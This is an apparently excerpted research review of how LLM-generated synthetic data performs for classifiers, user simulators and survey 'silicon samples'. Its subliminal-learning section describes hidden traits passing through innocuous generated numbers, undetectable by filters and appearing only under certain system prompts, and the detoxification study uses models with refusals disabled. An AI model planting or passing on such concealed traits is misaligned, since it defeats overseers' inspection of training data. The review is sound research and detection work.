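The taxonomy probably failed for a related reason. ChatGPT wrote equal numbers of each kind of sarcasm, but the team suspects that a few kinds account for most real sarcasm. A varied corpus can be as distorted as a narrow one if it doesn't reflect how common each kind is.

ChatGPT also labelled the test tweets directly, with no training examples, and scored 0.59. A developer who needed only labels could therefore have skipped the synthetic corpus. The comparison is three years old, and both the generator and the classifier were weak by current standards, so the later experiments are a better guide to the size of the gap.

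In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) studied detoxification, the rewriting of rude sentences in neutral language. A model learns this from pairs of rude and neutral sentences. They kept the neutral half of a human-made collection of pairs and had five language models, with their refusals disabled, write the rude half. They tested every trained model on the original human-written sentences, using a joint score that combines neutrality, meaning and fluency. The score was 0.481 after training on human pairs and between 0.428 and 0.459 after training on generated ones. When the generators instead added insults to negative film reviews, it fell to between 0.322 and 0.362.

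Pletenev and colleagues blame the generated text's narrow vocabulary. Qwen3 32B used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. However, the number of different insults in a training set is only weakly related to how well the resulting model did. Llama 3 72B's text had the fewest, 293 compared with 390 in the human data, yet the model trained on it left only 37 different insults in its output, close to the 34 left by the model trained on human text. Across all eleven training sets, the correlation between the number of different insults in the training text and the number left in the output is only about −0.12. Heavy repetition of a few words may still do harm, but a count of different words doesn't measure repetition.

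The source of the sentences made a larger difference. The models trained on film reviews preserved much less of each sentence's meaning (0.47 to 0.56 on the similarity measure, against 0.63 for human pairs), probably because the reviews were already negative before the generator made them rude. Generated text with varied insults is still a poor corpus if its subject matter is wrong.

Other recent work on abusive language is more favourable to generated data. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a system that infers types of speaker from real hateful posts and generates new posts for each type, and reports that detectors trained on the generated posts are effective. A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), includes a case in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on those labels performed as well as classifiers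 trained on human labels. The models supplied only the labels, so narrow wording was not an issue. In another case, GPT-4 wrote examples for classifying financial text, and each further batch helped less than the one before.

The detectors and classifiers that do well with generated text usually also rely on real text, in the form of personas, prompts or the posts being labelled. Generated text is therefore more useful for extending a small real sample than for replacing a missing one.

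### Why broad labels tolerate narrow text

Replacing all the human text with generated text worked best for the YouTube comments from Tripto and colleagues. Their emotion classifier did about as well when trained on generated comments as on human ones, although the generated comments were less varied. Training on both raised its score from 0.64 with human comments alone to 0.66.

The study's design partly explains this. For each of 37,941 human training comments, Tripto and colleagues picked a generated comment with the same emotion label, under the same video and of similar length where possible. This gave every training set the right share of each emotion, which a developer without real comments could not have ensured. The emotion labels used as correct answers in the test came from another automatic classifier rather than human readers, so the scores measure agreement with that classifier,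 including any mistakes it makes on real comments.

The gain from combining human and generated comments may also come from having more examples of the less common emotions. The team replaced some of the common neutral, joyful and surprised comments with generated examples of anger, disgust, fear and sadness, until each of those four emotions made up about a tenth of the training set. When trained on human comments alone, BERT found 34 percent of the fearful comments in the test. When trained on the mixture, it found 65 percent, although more of the comments it labelled as fearful were false alarms. Repeating the human examples of fear might have had some of the same effect, but the team did not build a training set that way.

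The result eases the earlier worry that a classifier will treat a machine-like style as a sign of a rare class. If BERT had relied mainly on that style, it would have found fewer of the real fearful comments.

A classifier trained on inaccurate generated text can still assign broad labels well to real comments. Suppose that real anger scores follow a bell curve centred at 0 for calm comments and at 2 for angry ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two kinds are equally common. The best rule is to call every comment that scores above 1 angry, which is right 84 percent of the time. If a generator gets both centres right but has only half the spread, the best cutoff for its comments is also 1, so a classifier trained on them does exactly as well on real comments as one trained on real data.

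If the generator exaggerates and centres its angry comments at 3, the cutoff moves to 1.5, and accuracy on real comments falls only slightly, from 84 to 81 percent. A test on synthetic text would hide this loss, because the same classifier would be right on 99.9 percent of the generator's own comments.

Estimating how often people are extremely angry is much harder with the same data. Among the real angry comments, 2.3 percent score above 4, but only about 1 in 30,000 generated ones do if they have the right centre and half the spread. A cutoff depends mostly on where the groups lie, while estimates of extremes and of differences within a group depend on the spread, which tends to be too small in generated text. Real comments also vary in many ways at once. If generated text never expresses anger through sarcasm, a classifier trained on it cannot learn that sarcasm may be angry.

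The difference appears in a second test by the same team, in which language models labelled comments under videos from Fox News, MSNBC and CNBC as conservative, liberal or neutral. The models first saw up to two example comments per class from the same video. Gemma 3 12B had a macro-F1 of 0.68 with human examples and 0.65 with generated ones. The share of liberal comments it recognised fell from 54 to 44 percent, while the share of neutral comments it recognised rose from 66 to 73 percent. The generated examples seem to have led it to read some partisan comments as neutral, which is a more serious error for a study of political disagreement than the small drop in macro-F1 suggests. The labels used for scoring again came from language models, this time by majority vote of three, so the test can't measure how well the models would agree with the commenters' own politics.

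### Predicting what people will write

Some developers want a model that writes the reply a person would have written, which requires much more than predicting a label. Wu and Khatua describe in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* how they spent about a month trying to build such a model from generated data. Both work on HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to simulate people.

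One example is a Reddit post asking whether politics on social media is ruining people's lives. Asked to comment, a language model gave a balanced answer. With a more careful prompt, it picked a side but gave much the same reasons over many attempts. The real commenters mocked the poster, described their feelings, or explained how Reddit had become more political. One disagreed, saying that many people do not have the privilege of ignoring politics.

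Wu and Khatua then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. They used BERTScore, which measures how close a generated reply is in meaning to a target reply. They trained one model with 10,000 synthetic targets and another with about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and computing power. The score rose steadily with the synthetic targets and barely changed with the real ones.

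To explain the gap, the team measured how predictable each kind of reply was to Qwen3-8B, which had produced neither set. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to the tokens of each reply. An average of −1 means a typical probability of 37 percent per token, and an average of −3 means 5 percent. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as Qwen3-8B's own, even though the two models come from different companies. The real replies were less predictable and varied much more.

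Wu and Khatua conclude that different language models produce text within the same narrow range, and that training on synthetic replies teaches a model to stay within it. They connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world. The evidence that different models share a narrow range is good, but it comes from only one pair of models. Text can also have low probability because it contains typos, slang or names, so the test does not distinguish these from unusual opinions.

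Each model's score measures how close it came to its own targets. The post does not report how the model trained on synthetic replies did when tested on real ones, so the experiment does not directly test transfer. It shows only that a method's progress on synthetic data does not predict its progress on real data, which is still a useful warning for anyone who tunes an algorithm on synthetic replies.

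The score may also have stayed flat because real replies are hard to predict. On the hypothetical forum, where 60 percent of replies are supportive, a model that reproduced the share of each stance exactly would match the stance of a randomly chosen reply only 46 percent of the time, while a model that always wrote a supportive reply would match it 60 percent of the time. Rewarding closeness to a single reply therefore favours the most common stance over the community's actual mix. A reward that compares whole sets of replies would better test whether the model has learned that mix.

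The blog post limits its conclusion to its own case and suggests that using a small amount of real data as a guide might produce better synthetic data. The team behind it built HumanLM on real replies.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

A stronger test is to try the trained models on real people. Developers increasingly train assistants by having them talk to a *user simulator*, a second language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. The simulator's messages are the synthetic data, generated one turn at a time. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and kept everything else the same.

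The simplest simulator was an ordinary assistant model, Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to play a human user who wants something. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third added a personality trait, such as impatience. For the last simulator, the team fine-tuned the same model on real people's messages to chatbots in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Two judge models scored every conversation, and training rewarded the assistant for high scores.

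The table gives judges' scores, from 0 to 100, for each assistant in conversation first with the kind of simulator it had trained with and then with the simulator fine-tuned on real users. The last column gives scores on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist for judging the answer.

| Training simulator | Score with that simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | WildBench checklist items met |
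|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 86.8 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personalities | 83.8 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 82.5 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

A developer who tested each assistant only on its own simulator would rank the four in exactly the reverse of their order with real users. The simplest role-playing simulator was cooperative and easy to satisfy, so the assistant trained with it earned the highest score but learned the least about real users. The simulator fine-tuned on real messages was vague and withheld information, as people often do.

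Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better response at each of at least five turns. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6 percent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 percent against the one trained with the role-player. Both of these margins are modest but well outside the range of chance.

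This is the most direct evidence in the literature covered here that the realism of simulated people affects how useful a trained model is to real people, but it has limits. The people in the study tried only the simplest role-playing version, so their choices don't indicate how much the better prompts would have narrowed the difference. WildBench draws its tasks from the same collection as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, which may favour that simulator, although the separate study with people had similar results. The assistants were also very small by current standards.

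A larger role-playing model did not help. Replacing the simulator that had personalities with the more capable Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B changed the WildBench result from 57.7 percent to 57.5 or 59.2 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. When simulators were fine-tuned on real users, a larger one did train a better assistant, with the result rising from 60.7 percent at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 64.8 percent at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model plays a user more fluently but not more realistically. If so, better generators alone will not fix a corpus written only from prompts.

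The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the checklist than the one trained with the simplest role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding, where tasks usually have a right answer and depend less on what a particular user wants.

The other experiments show the same division. Models trained on generated text predicted emotion labels almost as well as models trained on real text. They did worse on stance labels, mainly for one political side, and the attempt to predict individual replies made no progress on real data. The studies don't establish an exact threshold because they used different generators and measures, and only the Suh study varied the task while keeping the simulators fixed. But across the studies, generated text does best where everyone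 in a category can be treated as alike, and worst where the model has to tell people in the same category apart.

### Traits that no reader can find in the text

Someone who compares enough generated text with enough real text can see all the faults described so far. Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that generated data can also pass on a trait that does not appear in it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

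Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, independently repeated the main experiment. They told a generator in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and thought about it all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on numbers from a generator without that prompt.

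Copies trained on numbers from a model with a preference often adopted that preference, as Cloud and colleagues had found. The effects were strongest when the preference was for a politician instead of an animal. After training on numbers from a Qwen model that had been told to love Donald Trump, the downstream model named him in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving model's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is guessing, so reading the data or filtering for the word "panda" would not have prevented the transfer.

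The effect was almost absent in a Ministral model and weaker in a Gemma model than in Qwen, and chess moves passed on preferences less strongly than numbers did. Some Qwen copies became less likely to name the animal in question. Others changed in unintended ways. Among copies trained on animal-lovers' numbers, the share of clean one-word answers fell from about 99 to 50 percent, and copies trained on politicians' numbers became more willing to discuss politicians at all.

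Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the generator and the downstream model came from different base models, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the two models start with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the generator acquires its trait through one small change *u* in those weights. Its output on any input then shifts by about *Ju*, where *J* is the matrix of how strongly each weight affects the output. When the downstream model learns to copy the shifted output, its first small step points in the direction *JᵀJu*. The overlap between that step and *u* is *uᵀJᵀJu*, which equals the squared length of *Ju*, so it cannot be negative.

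The downstream model therefore moves towards the generator, or at least not away from it, whatever the training inputs are about. If the models start from different weights, the two copies of *J* differ, the overlap is no longer a square, and the step may go in any direction. The theorem covers one tiny training step on complete outputs. Real fine-tuning takes many larger steps on sampled text, so the theorem shows that there is a pull towards the generator but not how strong it is.

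*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found that preferences can pass between models that do not share a base. It used small Pythia models, a family whose developers trained several versions from different starting weights. Preferences passed between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data, and between models of different sizes. A shared start still makes transfer likely in theory, so choosing a generator from another family may reduce the risk without removing it.

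Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raise the strongest doubt about how much the effect matters in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's own weights and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its *rank*. They found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and high ranks, and absent when they fine-tuned the whole model. The replication by van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8, the same as the original experiments on open models, so it does not address this objection.

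The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When Nief and colleagues used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the copy trained on numbers from a model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers at rank 8. When they tested the same copy with a prompt that called it Qwen, it mentioned them in 0.9 percent. A developer could therefore test a model with one prompt, find no sign of the preference, and see it appear under another.

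Despite these limits, the effect is still relevant to synthetic corpora. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, and people who fine-tune a model on its own output use a shared base by design. Prompting a generator to love owls also resembles conditioning it to speak for a particular community. These experiments used numbers and chess moves, so forum comments may not carry hidden traits as strongly as numbers did. But a developer can run the same control by training a second copy on text from the generator without the conditioning and comparing how the two copies answer unrelated questions. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that once a trait reaches the first downstream model, it fades only slowly over later rounds of training.

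### Traces inside the trained model

A preference that can't be seen in the training text can still be detected in the model trained on it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the *activations* of 33 models before and after fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as invented advice on baking cakes, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

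The team gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the first five tokens. Since the text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, an unaffected model should show no meaningful pattern. They used an existing technique to translate the average difference into words, which for the cat-lover model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also scaled up the difference and added it back into the model while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned on the cake documents then wrote about baking.

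To check that they were not reading too much into such patterns, the researchers gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models after asking each at most five questions. Without the activation results, it did so for 39 percent, even with fifty questions. Its success rate on specific details was 30 percent with the results and 1 percent without them.

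Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the documents in a narrow corpus share a subject, so a model can lower its training error by representing that subject constantly, whatever text it is processing. When they removed this constant signal, all three models they tested did worse on the synthetic documents, and two did better on ordinary text. A downstream model fine-tuned only on generated posts about one dispute could likewise let that dispute influence its predictions about other subjects. Real posts on a single subject might cause the same problem, since it comes from the narrowness of the subject, but the experiment did not compare generated documents with human ones.

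Broad training in the style of an ordinary assistant left few or no traces, which suggests mixing in other text as a remedy. The team kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones weakened the traces considerably. With two ordinary documents for each synthetic one, adding the difference back into the model had almost no effect. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces vanished fastest. A developer who dilutes a synthetic corpus this way has to check that the model still learns what the corpus was meant to teach.

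## Survey tests on questions and issues the model has not seen

People often turn to generated text because nobody has collected opinions on the subject they care about. But when researchers train a classifier on comments under a set of videos and test it on real comments under the same videos, the test includes no new subjects. Surveys are good for testing models on new subjects because they record how a known group of people answered. Researchers prompt or fine-tune a model to answer as those people would, then compare its answers with theirs option by option. They call the simulated people *synthetic respondents* or *silicon samples*.

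### What counts as unseen

Researchers use the word "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty. In the easiest tests, the exact wording of the question is new, but the model's training text contains years of polls, news reports and arguments about the issue.

A harder test leaves a whole issue out of the fine-tuning data. Researchers might remove every question about firearms, fine-tune the model on the remaining survey answers and then test it on the removed questions. However, *pretraining*, the first round of training, still included a great deal of text about firearms.

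The hardest test concerns an event after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in 2024 cannot have read about a law first proposed in 2025.

Polling organisations publish their results and newspapers repeat them, so a model may reproduce a percentage from its training text. Only testing on events after the training cutoff rules this out. Rewording a question offers little protection if ten earlier polls asked nearly the same thing, and leaving an issue out of the fine-tuning data doesn't remove it from the pretraining data. Such recall is useful to a developer who only needs answers to new questions about old issues, but it becomes a problem when the developer treats a good score on those issues as evidence that the model can predict reactions to new events.

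To build a *topic split*, researchers sort questions by subject and keep whole subjects out of the fine-tuning data. If they assigned questions at random, one of two near-identical questions could end up in the fine-tuning data and the other in the test, which would make the test too easy. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveys its main panel in "waves", many of which have a theme, so researchers often hold out entire waves.

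In a *time split*, researchers test the model only on surveys that began after its training cutoff, and if they fine-tune it, they use only earlier answers. Even then, the stated cutoff can be imprecise, a model with a search tool can look up the result, and a recent survey may repeat a question that pollsters have asked for decades. The most informative design would compare the model's errors on similar questions from before and after the cutoff, because a jump in error would show how much memory had helped. Most survey studies use topic splits, so they provide little evidence of how well models predict opinions about new events.

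### Early results on American surveys

Argyle and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave it short descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and it reproduced the respondents' overall distribution of opinions. In the most demanding part of the test, the model predicted a person's answer to one question from their answers to eleven others. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle and colleagues compared only overall patterns there, without checking whether each prediction was right. The survey's results are also public, so memorization may explain some of the match.

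Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, measured how much harder it is to predict answers to a question that nobody has asked. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7b, a small open model, on the General Social Survey, which has interviewed Americans since 1972. Their data covered 68,846 people and 3,110 questions, all reduced to a yes-or-no form. They hid some of the answers and had the model predict them:

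| Hidden answers | AUC for individual answers | Correlation with real shares | Shares predicted within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 0.87 | 0.99 | about half |
| Everyone's answers in a given year | 0.86 | 0.98 | about half |
| Every answer ever given to the question | 0.73 | 0.67 | 12% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who said yes than to one who said no, so guessing gets 0.5. When the model was given no answers to a question, it still predicted individuals' answers better than guessing, but its estimates of public opinion were usually too far off to use. Kim and Lee advise against using such estimates to study trends or make important decisions.

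Matrix factorisation is an older method that uses only the pattern of answers, not the wording of the questions. It did almost as well as the language model when some people's answers were missing (0.85 against 0.87), but fell further behind when a whole year was missing (0.80 against 0.86). Using the wording therefore helps most when there are few real answers to learn from, which is also when the language model's predictions are least reliable.

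Another early test gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked it to rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) note in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later work usually cites this test as a success because the average ratings were about right, although its main findings were warnings.

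The synthetic ratings varied too little, so a researcher using them to plan a survey on partisan hostility would have concluded that 33 respondents were enough, when about 300 were needed based on the real data. The links between people's traits and their ratings were also unreliable. In regressions, which estimate how ratings change with a trait such as age while holding other traits fixed, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the real data. About a third of these had the opposite sign, so a researcher would have drawn the reverse conclusion.

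The same test showed *generator drift*, a change in the synthetic data a fixed prompt produces after the developer updates the generator. Identical prompts gave similar ratings in April and June 2023, but by July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest were slightly cooler. A researcher who collected half of a synthetic survey before the update and half after it would have recorded a softening of public opinion that came only from the update. A validation test therefore applies only to the model version tested. Researchers can prevent this drift by running an open model on their own computers, but they still need to record the exact version, prompt and settings.

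### Fine-tuning on real answers

More recent work trains models on real survey answers and then tests them on other questions. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,229 questions from Pew's panel, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as party, region and education. For each question and group, the model gives a probability to every answer option, and training moves these probabilities towards the shares of the group that chose each option. Training penalises the model most when it gives little probability to an answer that many people chose, which works against narrowing.

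The models predicted the answers to about 500 questions from 14 other waves of the same panel, some on subjects missing from the training set. Each prediction's error was its Wasserstein distance from the real answers. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.10 means the predicted split is off by 10 percentage points. Predicting an even split among the options gives an average distance of 0.178. Redrawing the real respondents at random gives 0.031, which is about as close as any prediction could be expected to come.

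With a prompt alone, Llama-2-7B scored 0.173, barely better than the even guess, and the larger Llama-3-70B scored 0.138. After fine-tuning, the four models scored between 0.094 and 0.106. Suh and colleagues report this as a reduction of 32 to 46 percent from the best baselines, but their published averages give 32 to 40 percent. On the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, the distance fell by a similar proportion, to between 0.096 and 0.121.

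Predictions also improved for age groups, which no training example described, by about as much as for the groups in the training set. The fine-tuned model gave similar predictions when prompts named groups with similar education, and its predictions grew further apart as the gap in education widened, as the real answers did. The untuned model showed no such pattern.

Adding more data of the same kind would improve the models only slowly. Training on a random quarter of the questions achieved 72 to 78 percent of the improvement from training on all of them. Suh and colleagues estimate that reaching a distance of 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions. They leave open whether the models can follow changes in opinion over time.

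*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested how well training on one issue carries over to another. Jo sorted Pew questions into eight topics, such as religion, gender and the environment, then fine-tuned a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Predictions improved for all but one pair of training and test topics. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the culture around technology.

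Some of this improvement may be unrelated to the topics. In a separate experiment with randomly split questions, the untuned model was 0.22 from the real answers on average. Adjusting a single temperature for all questions, which never changes the model's favoured answer, cut this to 0.17. Fine-tuning cut it to 0.13 on new questions. The temperature adjustment alone therefore gave more than half of the gain, without teaching the model anything about a particular issue. The larger gains between related topics suggest that the model also learned something about the issues, but Jo does not separate the two effects.

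Fine-tuning on opinion questions also made the model worse on a general-knowledge test in almost every subject shown. Jo trained another copy on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which reports how 100 people answered prompts such as naming something people read besides books. This copy improved only a little on new questions, and the jokes it wrote often stopped before the punchline. Open-ended answers are more like forum posts than multiple-choice answers are, so the strong survey results may not carry over to generated discussion.

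### New conditions are easier than new outcomes

Experiments show more clearly how much the definition of "unseen" matters. In a typical social science experiment, each participant reads one of several texts, called *conditions*, and then answers one or more questions, called *outcomes*. For example, participants might read a headline about young people's savings and then rate how worried they are about the economy. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.9 million answers from 210 such experiments on American samples. They fine-tuned models on some of the data and tested them on held-out conditions, outcomes or whole experiments.

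The table shows these results alongside the survey results for Llama-3-70B. All figures are Wasserstein distances, but the two studies calculated them differently, so the figures are comparable only within a study. The last column shows the distance between the real answers and a random redraw of them.

| Study and held-out material | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Random redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
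| Suh and colleagues: other waves of the same panel | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Suh and colleagues: another organisation's survey | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Kolluri and colleagues: new condition, familiar outcome | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Kolluri and colleagues: new outcome, familiar experiment | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Kolluri and colleagues: new experiment | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

The distance fell by 71 percent for new conditions, 49 percent for new outcomes and 26 percent for new experiments. For new conditions, it was then smaller than the difference between the real data and a redraw of it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models can predict how a change of text shifts people's answers but get the starting point of those answers wrong. When the outcome appeared in training, the model has already learned that starting point.

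The 71 percent may also have a simpler explanation than understanding of the new text. Many experimental texts change answers only slightly, so a model could do well on a new condition by repeating the answers from the other conditions of the same experiment. The study compares its models with untrained models and uniform guessing, but not with a program that copies those answers. For a developer who wants to predict the response to a new message, the relevant test is whether the model predicts the *change* the message causes.

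The result for new experiments is the most relevant to an unfamiliar subject, and it is modest. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse than a uniform guess (0.205 against 0.203). Fine-tuning brought it to 0.151, about 6 percent better than GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, which reached 0.161 with a few example answers in its prompt.

Fine-tuning also made predictions about individuals slightly worse, with accuracy on new experiments falling from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. This normally happens when a model is tuned to match the spread of answers. On the hypothetical forum, for example, a model that reproduced the mix of stances would match fewer individual replies than one that always supported the proposal.

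### Prompting without real answers

Prompted models have a harder task because they have not been trained on similar answers. Ku and colleagues tested three open models on a survey of Taiwanese voters from early 2024. For each respondent, the prompt gave five background traits and the person's answers to 28 questions, and the model predicted the answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1 percent of the answers correctly. A random forest, a standard statistical method, predicted 58.3 percent correctly after training on data from about 960 respondents.

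Ku and colleagues describe the language model's accuracy as roughly 90 percent of what a trained model can achieve. But always choosing the most common answer was right 46.6 percent of the time, and the language model could have matched that score without predicting anything about individuals, because its prompt listed how the whole population had answered each question. The random forest beat this baseline by 11.7 points and the language model by 5.5, a little under half as much.

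A simple statistical model that used only background traits scored 47.0 percent at predicting individual answers in this survey, barely above the baseline. Many synthetic surveys give the language model little more than such traits. The language models did best on questions closely tied to party loyalty, such as which party would best improve welfare (67 percent on average). They did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, where they scored 23 percent and the random forest scored 56 percent.

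Shor and colleagues found a similar reliance on party in the United States. They prompted about 30 models with the profiles of more than 17,000 respondents to a 2021 survey and asked for each person's position on 30 policies. The best models were right about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for always choosing the majority side. Regressions showed that the models relied heavily on the respondent's party and used other traits much less accurately. The team chose 2021 because it fell within every model's training period, so the results cannot show how much of the accuracy came from memory.

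Errors about different groups partly cancelled out in the totals. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the typical error in estimating overall support for a policy was 6.7 points, but it was 12 points among Democrats, 15 among independents and 25 among Republicans. GPT-3.5's answers also depended on the order of the information in the prompt. Across 100 random orderings of the same traits, its estimates of support for a single policy varied by 6 to 20 points, though some of this variation probably came from randomness in its answers.

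Several of the least favourable results come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so benefits if synthetic ones look unreliable. Its reports publish the real and synthetic percentages side by side, which makes the errors easy to check. For the first, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, gave OpenAI models the profiles of 1,500 Americans whom the company had surveyed in June 2025. The best model, GPT-4o mini, was off by an average of 4 points per answer option on approval of Donald Trump. It did much worse on a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes:

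| Answer | Real respondents | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The model's failure to answer "don't know" does not explain the whole error. Among real people who took a side, 61 percent wanted to keep the rules, so the model would still have predicted the wrong majority.

Morris presents zoning as an issue that arose after the model's cutoff, which the report gives as September 2024, but Americans had argued about zoning for years before that, and the question itself explained the proposal. The Trump question also asked about opinion in June 2025, so the model could not have memorised that month's polls either. The difference between the two results is therefore weak evidence about memory. A likelier reason for the difference is that the profiles included each person's party, which predicts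 approval of Trump far better than it predicts views on zoning.

Newer models and more information did not reliably fix the errors. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, tried GPT-5, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts that included each person's voting record and opinion on tariffs. The best set-up for voting intentions for Congress came within one point, but it was the least accurate on approval of Trump. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, the prompt with the most information had an error of 11.3 points.

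Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* used questions that pollsters and market researchers submitted in December 2025. When asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, every synthetic respondent answered "somewhat important", but only 43 percent of real people did. When asked how often it had been easy to get the healthcare they needed, 43 percent of real people said "always", but no synthetic respondent did. The model also exaggerated the role of income in the healthcare answers. Every synthetic respondent earning under $50,000 said "sometimes", while 40 percent of real people in that group said "always".

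### Why fine-tuned models succeed where prompted ones fail

Much of the conflict between the favourable and unfavourable results comes from how researchers collect the answers. The fine-tuning studies by Suh and Jo recorded the probability the model gave each option. Morris instead asked the model for each person's most likely answer. This method would badly distort the results even with a perfect model. In the hypothetical forum, where 60 percent of members support a proposal, a model that gave the most likely stance for every member would report unanimous support.

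This could explain the result on the question about degrees. In every age, income, education, party and racial group that Verasight reports, "somewhat important" was the most common real answer. If its prompt also asked for the most likely answer, a perfect model that knew only a person's group would have chosen that option every time, so the result may come only from a badly designed prompt. The prompt does not explain the healthcare result. "Always" was the most common real answer in several groups and was never chosen, so the model misjudged people's experience.

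Jo's temperature experiment suggests that fine-tuning also teaches the model how divided people usually are. This applies to almost any survey question, including one on an issue missing from the training data. A prompted model, especially one tuned to be a helpful assistant, usually starts out with too much probability on a single answer.

The two kinds of study also set different standards for success. Suh and colleagues compare their models with prompting, and the improvement is large. But an average distance of about 0.10 corresponds to an error of 10 points on a yes-or-no question, close to the 11.3-point error on immigration that Morris and colleagues call substantial. Fine-tuning reduces the typical error, but not enough for a model to replace a poll in a close contest.

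The studies of fine-tuned models by Suh, Jo and Kolluri split their data by topic, condition, outcome or experiment, and none designs its main test around the model's training cutoff. The favourable results therefore support using a model fine-tuned on real answers for new questions about familiar issues. They don't establish that the model could predict opinion about an event it has never read about, which is the hardest kind of question.

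### Matching the test to the intended use

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that no single score can show whether synthetic respondents are good enough. They propose checking three properties separately: *predictive validity*, whether the model is right about each person; *distributional validity*, whether the answers as a whole have the right average and spread; and *substantive validity*, whether the data preserve the relationships a researcher wants to study, such as differences between age groups.

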